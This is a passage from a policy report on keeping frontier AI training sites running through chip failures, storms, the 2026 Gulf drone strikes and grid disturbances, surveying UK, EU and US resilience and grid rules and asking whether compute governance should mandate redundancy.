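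Douillard and colleagues simulated the goodput of very large clusters, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

| Number of learners | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training that can shrink after a failure) | 88% | 58% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% |
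| 16 | 99% | 93% |

Douillard and colleagues chose the failure rate and cluster sizes arbitrarily, so the comparison between rows means more than any single figure. The simulated failures affect chips, not whole sites. The design assumes that each part of the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps working when its learner fails. If that part were in the same building as the learner, a power cut would stop both. To survive the loss of a site, an operator would need to place the syncer's parts, or copies of them, somewhere else. They keep ordinary checkpoints as the fallback for failures the method can't handle.

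Google DeepMind (2026) also ran a real test across the United States, over links between regions that carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Eight learners in four regions trained a 12-billion-parameter model at about the same speed as eight learners in one data center. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Google DeepMind calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

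Slow links between sites could make recovery the bottleneck for a frontier model. A returning learner may take up to 24 steps to copy the model's state without delaying the others, which is eight minutes at 20 seconds a step. Copying a state the size of Lablup's 1.3 TB checkpoint in that time takes about 22 gigabits per second, and larger models would need more. Dedicated fiber can carry far more than 22 gigabits per second, so a company like Microsoft could manage it.

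Model quality suffered little in Google's tests. Models with 5 billion parameters scored within about a point of conventionally trained ones on average across text and vision benchmarks, even with frequent simulated failures. After fine-tuning, the results varied more, with scores about 3 points lower on a knowledge test and 5 to 12 points higher on a mathematics test. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 learners.

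Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that another group's variant of DiLoCo was found in 2025 to produce worse models than ordinary training. They think the method compares better as models grow, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, cites earlier research that suggests the same. But Google compared quality only for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and no company has published a frontier model trained this way.

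The method also makes it easier to bring in a replacement site. In an experiment with a model of 2 billion parameters, doubling the number of learners for half of the total computation cut training time by a quarter, the most possible, while ordinary training gained nothing from the same extra chips. The learners can also use different generations of chips, which helps in an emergency, when a company has to take whatever capacity is free.

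### How much computing one site holds

Epoch AI expects Abilene to host OpenAI's largest cluster. It estimates the campus's capacity at 764,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, when Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and at 1.02 million by November. At the rental price, the finished site provides computing worth $2.4 million an hour, or $59 million a day.

Few other sites could take over a training run that uses all of Abilene. Microsoft's Atlanta site has about three-quarters of Abilene's computing capacity, and OpenAI probably uses only part of it. If OpenAI could use the whole Atlanta site, a run with 45 days left at Abilene would take about 60 days to finish there, and the site's other work would have to stop. On a tenth of Abilene's chips, the run would take about 15 months to finish.

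A destroyed site would take longer to replace than a training run usually lasts. At Abilene, the first building opened about 16 months after land clearing began, and Epoch AI's dates put the opening of the last two at about 29 months. The company would also be competing with other buyers for the new building's chips.

Most failures would affect less than a whole campus, because a campus has several buildings. Losing one building at Abilene would remove an eighth of the computing capacity. Dividing a job among buildings, as Meta does, helps with a fault inside one building but does little against an event that affects the whole campus.

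### Storms and heat

*AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps 2,660 US data centers against natural hazards and power outages. The hazard data come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index, which rates each census tract by its expected annual loss, adjusted for the community's vulnerability and resilience. The outage data come from county records for 2014 to 2022. The study counts the data centers in hot spots, which are areas with high values surrounded by other areas with high values.

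| Hazard | Data centers in hot spots | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 913 | 34% |
| Tornado | 793 | 30% |
| Earthquake | 765 | 29% |
| Number of power outages | 502 | 19% |
| Wildfire | 275 | 10% |
| River flooding | 259 | 10% |
| Coastal flooding | 251 | 9% |

A data center in a hot spot is not necessarily likely to fail. The index measures losses to the whole community, so an area with many expensive buildings can rate high even if its data centers are sturdy. The outage records count all electricity customers in a county, most of whom depend on local lines that a large training site bypasses. The study also gives every data center equal weight, whatever its size.

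For a company choosing two sites, the maps are more useful than the totals. Hurricanes threaten the East Coast and earthquakes threaten the West, while the middle of the country has tornadoes and river floods. Every region has some hazard, but two sites in different regions can avoid sharing the same one. Esparza and colleagues also ranked counties by combined vulnerability, and the lowest scores were in northern Minnesota and Michigan. None of the 15 counties on their list had a data center, which suggests that companies rarely choose a site for its low hazard alone.

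They found 265 data centers in places with high values for both hurricanes and outages. Their combined figures for earthquakes and outages are identical to those for earthquakes alone, which looks like an error, so the combined figures are best ignored.

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, cites a finding by the analytics firm First Street in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that 79% of 97 data center markets face acute climate hazards such as flooding, extreme wind and wildfire. This share is much higher than any in the table, partly because it combines several hazards and counts markets instead of buildings. The think tank recommends spreading important systems over data centers hundreds of miles apart.

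Esparza and colleagues leave out heat, which can affect many sites at once. A heat wave can cover several states for a week, raising demand on the grid while making cooling equipment less effective. If coolant returns to a dry cooler at 55°C, a rise in the outside air temperature from 35°C to 40°C cuts the heat that the cooler can reject by a quarter. The site can respond by running its chips more slowly. Forecasts give several days' notice of heat waves and hurricanes, which is enough time to send a checkpoint to another site, or to move the job if chips are free there.

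Sites that are far apart still share some risks. The two Fairwater sites are far enough apart that most storms would miss at least one, but both connect to the grid that serves the eastern half of the country. A collapse of the whole grid would affect both, although past blackouts have hit only parts of it. A faulty software update or a shared design flaw can also stop distant sites on the same day.

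### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drone strikes damaged data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). The company described structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from fire suppression.

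AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them with their own power, cooling and networks, so that a region can lose one zone and keep working. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* points out that this design covers the failure of one zone, not an attack on several. Spare generators and a second power path do not prevent common-cause failures from war.

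In September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Even if a struck site had reopened then, its availability for the year could not have exceeded about 46%. Some customers also lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

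These were cloud data centers, and none of the reports mentions a frontier training run. A run there would have lost the use of its chips for months, and might also have lost any checkpoint copied only to another zone in the same region. In March AWS told its customers to restore from backups in other regions and to consider moving their work there, but only customers who already had such backups or could still reach their data could do so.

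## Existing rules on backup power and resilience

Companies mostly decide how many generators to buy and where to keep copies of a model. Some rules concern a large training site's duty to keep running, or at least to manage the risk of stopping. Others protect the grid by requiring the site to cut its load on request or to stay connected through a disturbance. Lawmakers wrote the first group mainly for data centers that many customers depend on, and those rules seldom cover power or cooling in detail. The grid rules are more exact, and regulators adopted or proposed most of them in 2026.

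### The United Kingdom

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, as it had done for energy and water. The designation gives operators closer contact with the government in an emergency but imposes no duties on them. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would impose duties by making data centers an essential service under the country's main cybersecurity regulations for infrastructure. The bill covers sites with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner, so any frontier training site would qualify.

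An operator would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to its systems, and report serious incidents to the regulator within 24 hours. The regulations treat availability as part of security, so a power or cooling failure could count as an incident even without an attack. They set no minimum number of generators or pumps and no minimum fuel reserve. An operator with a strong grid connection could argue that generators would be disproportionate for training, and the regulator would have to decide.

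The UK government justifies the bill partly on the grounds that 28% of businesses, and 62% of large ones, rely on data center services. A site that trains models for one company has few such customers, so the regulator may require less of it.

The House of Commons finished its work on the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). It was still a bill on September 10, when the law firm Gowling WLG updated its guide, *Data and Cyber School*. The duties would start some time after the bill becomes law. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* predicts that ministers will introduce them through further regulations, after the government has written codes of practice. Those codes could be more specific about power and cooling.

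### The European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive goes further than the British bill, which Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* describes as a much more limited overhaul. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024. It requires data center providers to protect their systems and the physical environment around them against all hazards, to plan for business continuity, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. Large providers that break the rules face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

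A European Commission regulation adopted in October 2024 adds detailed requirements for data center and cloud providers, including some on power and cooling. Where appropriate, a provider must protect its facilities from failures of electricity, water, gas, ventilation and air conditioning, consider redundancy in these utilities, and arrange emergency supplies such as generator fuel. It must also test its electricity supply and temperature control. A provider that decides one of these measures is not appropriate must document why.

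The same regulation requires "at least partial redundancy" of facilities, equipment and supplies, based on the provider's own risk assessment. Of the British, EU and US rules on keeping a data center running, this comes closest to a redundancy requirement, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. A spare pump and a second transformer might satisfy it at one site, and it doesn't require 2N or generator backup for every GPU.

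Some training sites may fall outside these rules. The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own use, and this could apply to a developer that trains its own models in its own building. If the company also sells cloud computing, the directive covers it as a cloud provider. Coverage also depends on national law, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully adopted the directive.

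The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with storms, sabotage and other physical threats, but it exempts digital infrastructure from its resilience duties to avoid overlapping with NIS2. Digital infrastructure is still one of the directive's sectors, and member states had until July 17, 2026, to name the organizations it covers.

### The United States

Data centers are not among the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors that US policy recognizes. The list dates from a 2013 presidential directive, and a 2024 memorandum kept it. In spring 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard testimony on whether to add data centers, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained that no federal agency is clearly responsible for understanding the risk to data centers or leading the response to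 an attack on one.

Adding data centers to the list of critical infrastructure sectors would not by itself require them to have backup generators. Being in a listed sector mainly gives companies a federal agency to work with, and most of that work is voluntary. Some sectors, such as electricity, do have binding reliability rules, but those come from separate laws.

No general federal law requires a private data center to keep its computers running through an outage. Building and fire codes require emergency power for safety systems such as alarms and exit lighting, but not for GPUs. A US training site can therefore lawfully run its GPUs without generators, a UPS or a second power path, as Microsoft's Atlanta site does.

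### Who regulates a site's effect on the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and approves the reliability standards that NERC writes. Texas has its own grid, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of it under the state's Public Utility Commission. This section describes the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

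| Rule | Size from which it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Law since June 2025 |
| ERCOT's ride-through rule | ERCOT's large loads, which start at 75 MW | In force since August 1, 2026, mostly for newer sites |
| NERC's standards for computing loads | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more | Proposed to FERC |
| PJM's connection rules | 50 MW at one location | Proposed to FERC |
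| New York's connection rules | 50 MW at one site or several close together | Proposed to FERC |

A frontier site with a grid connection is well above all of these thresholds. The duties come with the connection, so they don't apply to an islanded site.

### Cutting load in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6 requires large customers that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when the grid operator orders blackouts. Texas RE's *Large Load Update* describes this as part of the law's wider expectations for large loads. The Public Utility Commission writes the detailed rules.

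The law does not require backup generators, but a customer must disclose generators that can carry at least half of its load. In an emergency, ERCOT can have the utility tell the customer either to run them or to cut its load. Both options give the grid the same relief, but a site with generators can keep training, while a site without them has to slow its chips or stop.

### Riding through a disturbance in Texas

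ERCOT's ride-through rule is the most exact of the requirements now in force. The Public Utility Commission approved ERCOT's *Board Priority* (2026), the document that contains it, on July 9, 2026. ERCOT had recorded many events since October 2022 in which large computing loads left the grid during an ordinary voltage disturbance. The rule sets how long a site must stay connected at each voltage:

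| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

During a deep voltage dip, the site may draw less power, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The site must also stay connected while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if the frequency is somewhat outside that range.

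The data centers that disconnected during the 2024 event in the eastern United States would have broken this rule if they had been in Texas. Each voltage dip was much shorter than the time a site must stay connected, yet most of the data center load stayed off the grid for hours. A battery UPS that returns the load to the grid within two seconds would comply, but a rotary UPS that needs a manual transfer would not.

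In practice, the rule requires a newly connected Texas site to have a little on-site energy storage, although it does not mention a UPS. Servers that shut down in a deep voltage dip cannot be back at full power within two seconds, so a hall without storage to keep them running through the dip would fail the test.

Pumps, fans and chillers may trip whenever the voltage falls below 35%, and ERCOT then leaves their load out of the 90% calculation. Operators should be careful about using this exemption, because a site could comply while its chips run at full power with no coolant flowing and overheat within seconds. The exemption doesn't apply in shallower dips, so a site whose cooling all trips in a 15% sag could miss the 90% mark for that reason alone.

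The rule exempts sites that were drawing power, or had ERCOT's written approval to do so, by November 14, 2025. It also exempts some projects that had signed their agreements and paid for their connections by then. A site loses the exemption if it later makes a large enough change. The cutoff date was one of the main disputes. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, first asked for January 1, 2027, and then, with Google's support, for June 30, 2026. A group of industrial power customers argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers and wanted the requirements turned into guidance.

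Technology companies say the rule could cost them billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. A full UPS costs $0.8–1.0 billion per gigawatt at the rough price used earlier, so the total could reach billions if several gigawatts of new sites would otherwise have had no UPS. But many sites would have had one anyway, and the rule requires far less storage than a normal UPS provides.

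A site that fails to ride through a disturbance faces no immediate penalty, according to Utility Dive. It has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 more to carry it out, so fixing the fault could take about a year, or more if ERCOT allows it. As a stronger sanction, ERCOT can order a site that poses an imminent risk to the grid to disconnect until its owner shows that it can comply. For 100,000 GPUs at the rental price, each day offline would cost $5.8 million.

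### NERC's standards for computing loads

NERC's mandatory standards apply to the companies on its registry, such as transmission owners and power plants. A data center has traditionally been only a customer, so it had no duties under them. That is why NERC's first strong measure of 2026 went to the grid companies. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert of May 4, lists seven actions, including:

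- collecting data on each site's UPS settings, protective devices and on-site generators
- testing a site before it opens, where possible at full load and with the voltage 10% above and below normal
- installing recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance.

NERC issued the alert after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. The companies had to report back by August 3, but they did not have to take the actions in the alert, and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

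On July 16, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file one or more standards for computing loads, and rules for registering their owners, by December 31. NERC had already planned to do this, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gives. By August, NERC (2026) had proposed adding two categories to its registry, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. Registered data center companies would have to follow the standards that apply to them, and federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day.

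NERC narrowed its proposal by raising the threshold. The May alert gave a draft threshold of 20 MW at 60 kV, with more than 1 MW of computing equipment. By October, the standards had passed their final industry ballot with a threshold of 50 MW at 100 kV (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and they cannot take effect until FERC approves them.

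FERC expects this first set to cover the most urgent actions. NERC must file its plan for a second set by March 1, 2027, and says it expects minimum ride-through levels to follow that year. A draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as the baseline, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. If NERC adopts it, new sites across most of the country would need enough storage to bridge a voltage dip, as those in Texas already do.

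### Federal rules on connecting to the grid

FERC is also changing the terms on which large sites can connect. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed it to consider new rules for loads above 20 MW. FERC then asked for comments on questions including whether sites that agree to curtailment should get through connection studies faster. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones, rather than writing one national rule. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the answers the operators filed in the autumn.

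PJM proposes three services that would let a site connect sooner if it accepts curtailment under certain conditions. A customer would have to show that it can cut its power use within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and the second would end it. PJM wants several of these changes to start on March 16, 2027.

Five minutes is long enough for a training job to save a checkpoint and stop cleanly. If it failed to do so, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose about $690 million over 120 idle days, at the rental price, unless it had another source of power. An operator on this service would have good reason to test its shutdown procedure often and make sure it works without staff on hand.

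PJM's proposal would also affect sites that use the grid to back up their own power plant. A customer could subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with some exemptions. A site with a 300 MW load and a 300 MW plant would count as at least 250 MW of load, even if it drew nothing from the grid on most days. Grid backup would therefore cost more. PJM filed ride-through requirements on the same day, November 16, to prevent a repeat of the July 2026 event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

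New England would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply with them. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central plains, already offers non-firm service for up to seven years while a site waits for grid upgrades. It now proposes a second non-firm service that would cut a site's power to zero whenever the local price of electricity passed $25 per megawatt-hour. At the rental price, a megawatt-hour of training is worth roughly $2,400, nearly a hundred times that threshold, so this service suits cryptocurrency miners much better than AI developers.

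Congress may also have made interruptible (non-firm) service cheaper. CoinInsider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that President Trump signed a law on December 3, 2026, that gives FERC 90 days to revise its transmission pricing policy for computing facilities. Facilities that choose non-firm service would pay less, although the law doesn't set the discount. CoinInsider is a cryptocurrency news site, and its account needs checking against the statute.

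### Backup generators in a grid emergency

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the US Energy Department to order power plants and other generators to run in an emergency. Before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators about using the backup generators at data centers and other industrial sites as a last resort before blackouts. Several operators asked for orders allowing this and received them, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*, which does not give the amount of backup capacity the operators used.

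Backup generators normally run when the grid fails, but an order to run them to help prevent a blackout makes a site burn fuel while the grid still works. A site with 48 hours of diesel that runs for 12 hours under such an order has 36 hours left if the blackout comes anyway, and winter storms can delay fuel deliveries. The operator of a training site could reasonably prefer to save a checkpoint and cut its load, which relieves the grid by the same amount and keeps the fuel for the pumps, storage and network.

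### Air permits

Clean-air rules from the Environmental Protection Agency limit how long backup generators can run when there is no emergency. An engine that counts as an emergency engine may run without a time limit in a real emergency, such as a loss of grid power, and for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. The owner may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes, but can be paid for supplying power during them only under narrow conditions. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down a broader allowance for engines that helped the grid in emergencies.

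These limits make diesel a poor way to cover regular curtailment. The site in the earlier example, which accepts ten-hour cuts on ten days a year, would need 100 hours of backup power, twice the most the rules allow for such uses. An operator who plans to run through curtailment on diesel needs engines with a non-emergency permit and stricter exhaust controls. When a grid operator asks a site to switch to its generators while the grid is still supplying power, the engines may not qualify as running in an emergency. However, a company that follows an order under section 202(c) is not liable for breaking environmental rules in doing so.

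Permits can also limit how many generators a site installs, since regulators add up what all of them could emit. They commonly assume that an emergency engine runs 500 hours a year. At about 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, the 53 engines of a 131 MW site could emit roughly 400 metric tons a year. A new site that could emit more than about 227 metric tons a year (250 US tons) usually needs a more demanding federal permit. The operator can avoid this by accepting a cap of about 285 hours a year per engine, well above the 57 hours at which generators pay for themselves at the rental price. Spare engines also count toward the total, so a site with many of them may have to accept a lower cap.

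State regulators issue most of these permits and can be stricter, but they have less control during a real outage, as Virginia's agency found when the data center in Sterling ran on diesel.

### Laws on frontier AI

The main laws on frontier AI do not require backup power or cooling. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Those incidents include loss of control over a model and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, so an ordinary power failure would not be reportable. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, takes a similar approach.

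The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering backup power and resilience. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use, but they do not have to show that the supply is reliable. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. That duty could cover an attack on the software that controls a site's pumps or switchgear, but it would not cover a frozen pipe or a failed transformer.

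## Whether compute governance should require redundancy

The laws on frontier AI contain no rule on generators or pumps, and few researchers have asked whether they should. Writing on compute governance mostly covers chips and training runs, and writing on data center resilience mostly covers attacks and public services. Much of the reasoning below is therefore inference from the costs and failure rates worked out earlier. Published positions appear under their authors' names.

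### What compute governance is for

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, their output is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them. Governments can use these properties in three ways:

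- Visibility: finding out who is developing and using advanced AI, for example by requiring companies to report very large training runs.
- Allocation: influencing which AI systems companies build, who builds them and how fast, for example by steering chips toward beneficial projects.
- Enforcement: preventing or punishing violations, for example by having a cloud company cut off a developer or by making chips that stop working without a valid license.

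They describe four mechanisms under each heading and call the ones built into chips highly speculative. They disagree about which mechanisms, if any, are desirable. None of the twelve mechanisms concerns backup power or cooling.

Since then, governments have set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), and California's law applies above 10²⁶. A US order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ from October 2023 to January 2025. Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that countries ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes 20 technical mechanisms for monitoring,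 verification and enforcement, and rates each from deployable now to speculative.

### What spare equipment adds to these aims

Redundancy does little for visibility because it does not show who is training what, and it can make a site harder to assess from outside. An analyst who estimates a site's computing load by counting its coolers in a satellite image would get twice the true figure if the cooling were 2N.

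A redundancy rule would affect the allocation of compute, but only crudely. At the prices used earlier, generators, UPS units and a second distribution path add about a tenth to the cost of a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, and waiting for the equipment could delay the opening. This would slow AI development slightly, and Sastry and colleagues discuss changing the pace of progress as a possible use of compute governance. But the rule would slow careful and reckless developers equally, and a government that wanted to slow training could limit it directly.

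Redundancy matters most for enforcement, because the controls need electricity too. Some proposed controls would also create new single points of failure. Suppose every AI chip needed a license that a regulator renews over the internet. If the licensing service went down for longer than the licenses last, every site would stop at once, however many generators it had. If licenses lasted a week and were renewed daily, sites could keep running through a six-day outage, but the regulator would need up to a week to stop a site by refusing renewal.

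Sastry and colleagues also discuss multiparty control, in which chips start a large job only after several parties have signed it cryptographically. If three parties must all sign and each is reachable 99.9% of the time, the scheme is unavailable for about 26 hours a year. If any two of the three are enough, the downtime falls to under two minutes, but no single party can veto a run. Training jobs restart often, so a signature would have to cover the whole run. Otherwise, a signer's outage could delay any restart.

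### Two proposals to protect AI data centers

In a June 2026 report, the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that keeping AI data centers running is now a national security priority. It asks the president to make them the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The designation would cover the largest sites, as defined by the threshold in a 2025 executive order on data center permitting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would publish minimum security standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and operators would have to report cyber incidents. A permanent body would coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy and communications, map how data centers depend on those services, and run joint exercises.

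The think tank also wants more data centers, so that work can move when one fails. It describes a fully fault-tolerant design as 2N, meaning that the operator duplicates "the entire system", including the AI hardware. Engineers normally use 2N to mean a duplicate power or cooling path. A full set of backup power and a second distribution path would cost $55–62 million a year, and keeping a second set of 100,000 GPUs idle would cost roughly 35 times as much. The think tank takes its definition from a federal guideline on data storage, where duplicate hardware is common and relatively cheap. Its policy recommendations do not include a legal requirement for 2N.

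More sites would also need more electricity. The same report cites estimates that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 is stalled and that seven of 13 major US grid regions will fall below their critical safety margins by 2030. A standby site uses little power while idle, but the grid must be able to supply its full load when work moves there.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made a similar proposal in August 2026 in *The Invisible Backbone*, which calls for designating the whole AI sector, from chip design to deployed services, as critical infrastructure. A lead agency would develop security and resilience standards with industry and identify the most important companies for priority protection. ARI also wants Congress to have CISA audit AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. ARI's definition of the sector includes power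 plants on AI campuses, so the standards could cover power and cooling, but ARI does not suggest how many spare generators or hours of fuel sites should have.

ARI's argument for designation rests mainly on threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, stolen models, and flaws that spread from one model to everything built on it. These threats are necessary to the argument because the White House declined to add space and bioeconomy sectors in 2024, and it rejected the bioeconomy sector because the risks "were not unique enough". Power and cooling failures are not unique to AI, so they are a weak reason to create a new sector, although a new sector could still lead to rules about them.

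### Public services that depend on AI

Both groups say an outage could disrupt essential services. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, meaning that the system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. ARI notes that the Food and Drug Administration uses AI in reviewing drug applications and that the military has used it for targeting in Iran. In a 2024 survey ARI cites, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week.

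All of these services use finished models. If a training run stops for a week, a hospital or agency keeps the model it already has and gets the next one a little later. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. An inference site that many hospitals use could qualify. A site that only trains models would be unlikely to, unless the country urgently needed the model being trained.

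Backup power also protects against only some kinds of service failure. ARI points out that a data center running on its generators still cannot serve users if its fiber links are down. It also says most AI data centers have only short-term backup, which would not last through a prolonged attack. A rule requiring 12 or 48 hours of fuel would not solve that problem, since a large transformer can take years to replace. A second site in another region protects against both fiber failures and long power outages, and a contract with a second AI provider also protects against a faulty model.

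Government buyers can already insist on redundancy. According to the American Security Project, the federal program that approves cloud services requires high-impact providers to maintain adequate redundancy, based on a risk assessment and recovery goals. The requirement does not cover commercial AI data centers or the private companies that run most critical infrastructure. A private hospital or water company would have to negotiate its own terms, and a small one has little bargaining power. This is a better argument for protecting certain customers than for requiring redundancy at every AI site.

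### Harm to other grid users

The usual economic argument for regulation is that a large site's failure or disconnection can harm other electricity customers, and the site's owner has little reason to count their losses. But in the disturbances of 2024 and 2026 in the eastern United States, most of the data centers disconnected from the grid because their backup systems took over. More UPS units and generators with the same settings would have made the sudden loss of load larger. *Flexing their intelligence* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that Wannie Park, whose startup works with data centers, was surprised only that such events are not more common. The remedy is ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance, which needs a small amount of storage and the right settings. Grid regulators are already writing rules for it.

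Moving work between sites can cause a similar problem in reverse. Simonovich and Beato, in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, warn that when an outage moves data services to another area, the load there can rise rapidly. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which sells power equipment, and Beato for the World Economic Forum. They suggest regular, planned runs on backup power so that data centers and grid operators can practice the changeover.

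Backup generators can also help the grid when it runs short of power. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use theirs during a heat wave, leaving more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Another emergency order, issued on October 12 and lasting until October 16, let PJM direct data centers to switch to backup if necessary. The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026) reports that the department had estimated the country's unused backup generation at 35 GW.

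That public benefit might justify asking new sites that serve users to install generators. Unlike training sites, which can save a checkpoint and stop, these sites cannot stop without cutting off their customers.

### Security and monitoring during a power failure

Security systems at a training site must keep working during a power failure, which a thief or hostile insider could use as cover. Door locks, cameras, intrusion alarms and the systems that protect stored models all need electricity. Stolen models could harm people far from the site, so the operator does not bear the whole loss. Leak detectors and fire alarms also need power, and if they fail, staff and firefighters bear some of the harm.

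Monitoring equipment installed for a regulator could lose power while the chips keep running on a UPS or generator, and an operator who wanted to hide a training run could cause such a failure on purpose. If the chips and the monitor lose power together, the regulator misses nothing, because no training is taking place. A rule would therefore have to ensure that the monitor runs for at least as long as the chips do, and that the chips cannot restart until it is working again. A simple way to do this is to power the monitor from the same backup supply as the chips and give it a small battery of its own and a log that records every loss of power.

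These systems use little electricity. As a rough assumption, security, monitoring, control systems and emergency cooling together need 5% of a 106 MW computing load. At the earlier price of $1.8–2.0 million per megawatt for a UPS, batteries and generators, backing them up costs about $10 million, or $1.3 million a year. The site earns $1.3 million in five or six hours at the rental price. Most operators probably protect these systems already, so a rule would be cheap but have limited effect.

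### Whose loss a halted run is

The main argument against requiring redundancy for training is that the site's owner and its customers bear nearly all of the loss from an outage, and that loss is mostly financial. Sastry and colleagues recommend using controls on compute only where a risk justifies acting before any harm has occurred, and an idle training site is an ordinary business risk.

Landlords who owe only rent credits are a partial exception, but their tenants are some of the largest companies in the world and can require generators in the lease. Governments might also see a delayed model as a national loss, in which case they could pay for the protection. At a site where the supply is available 99% of the time, full redundancy would cost $55–62 million a year and save at most about $21 million in idle time, so the subsidy would have to be at least $34–41 million a year.

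### Scarce equipment and diesel fumes

Requiring redundancy at training sites would increase demand for equipment that is already scarce. If the rule applied to 10 GW of new sites, they would need 4,000 generators of 2.5 MW each, costing about $8 billion. Hospitals, water utilities and inference sites buy from the same manufacturers and have more use for backup generators. A short deadline could also push owners toward substitutes from untested suppliers, which the Uptime Institute already links to several failures. A government could phase the rule in, or require only that new buildings leave room to add backup later.

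Generators also pollute. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026), in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, warn that overlooking the role of diesel backup could mean more pollution and noise for residents. They are from Inlyte Energy, a battery company that would gain if data centers bought fewer engines, but their concern fits the day on diesel in Virginia. At the 6 grams per kilowatt-hour used earlier, a 131 MW site that ran entirely on diesel during 100 hours of curtailment a year would emit about 79 metric tons of nitrogen oxides, while a training site that stopped for those hours would emit none.

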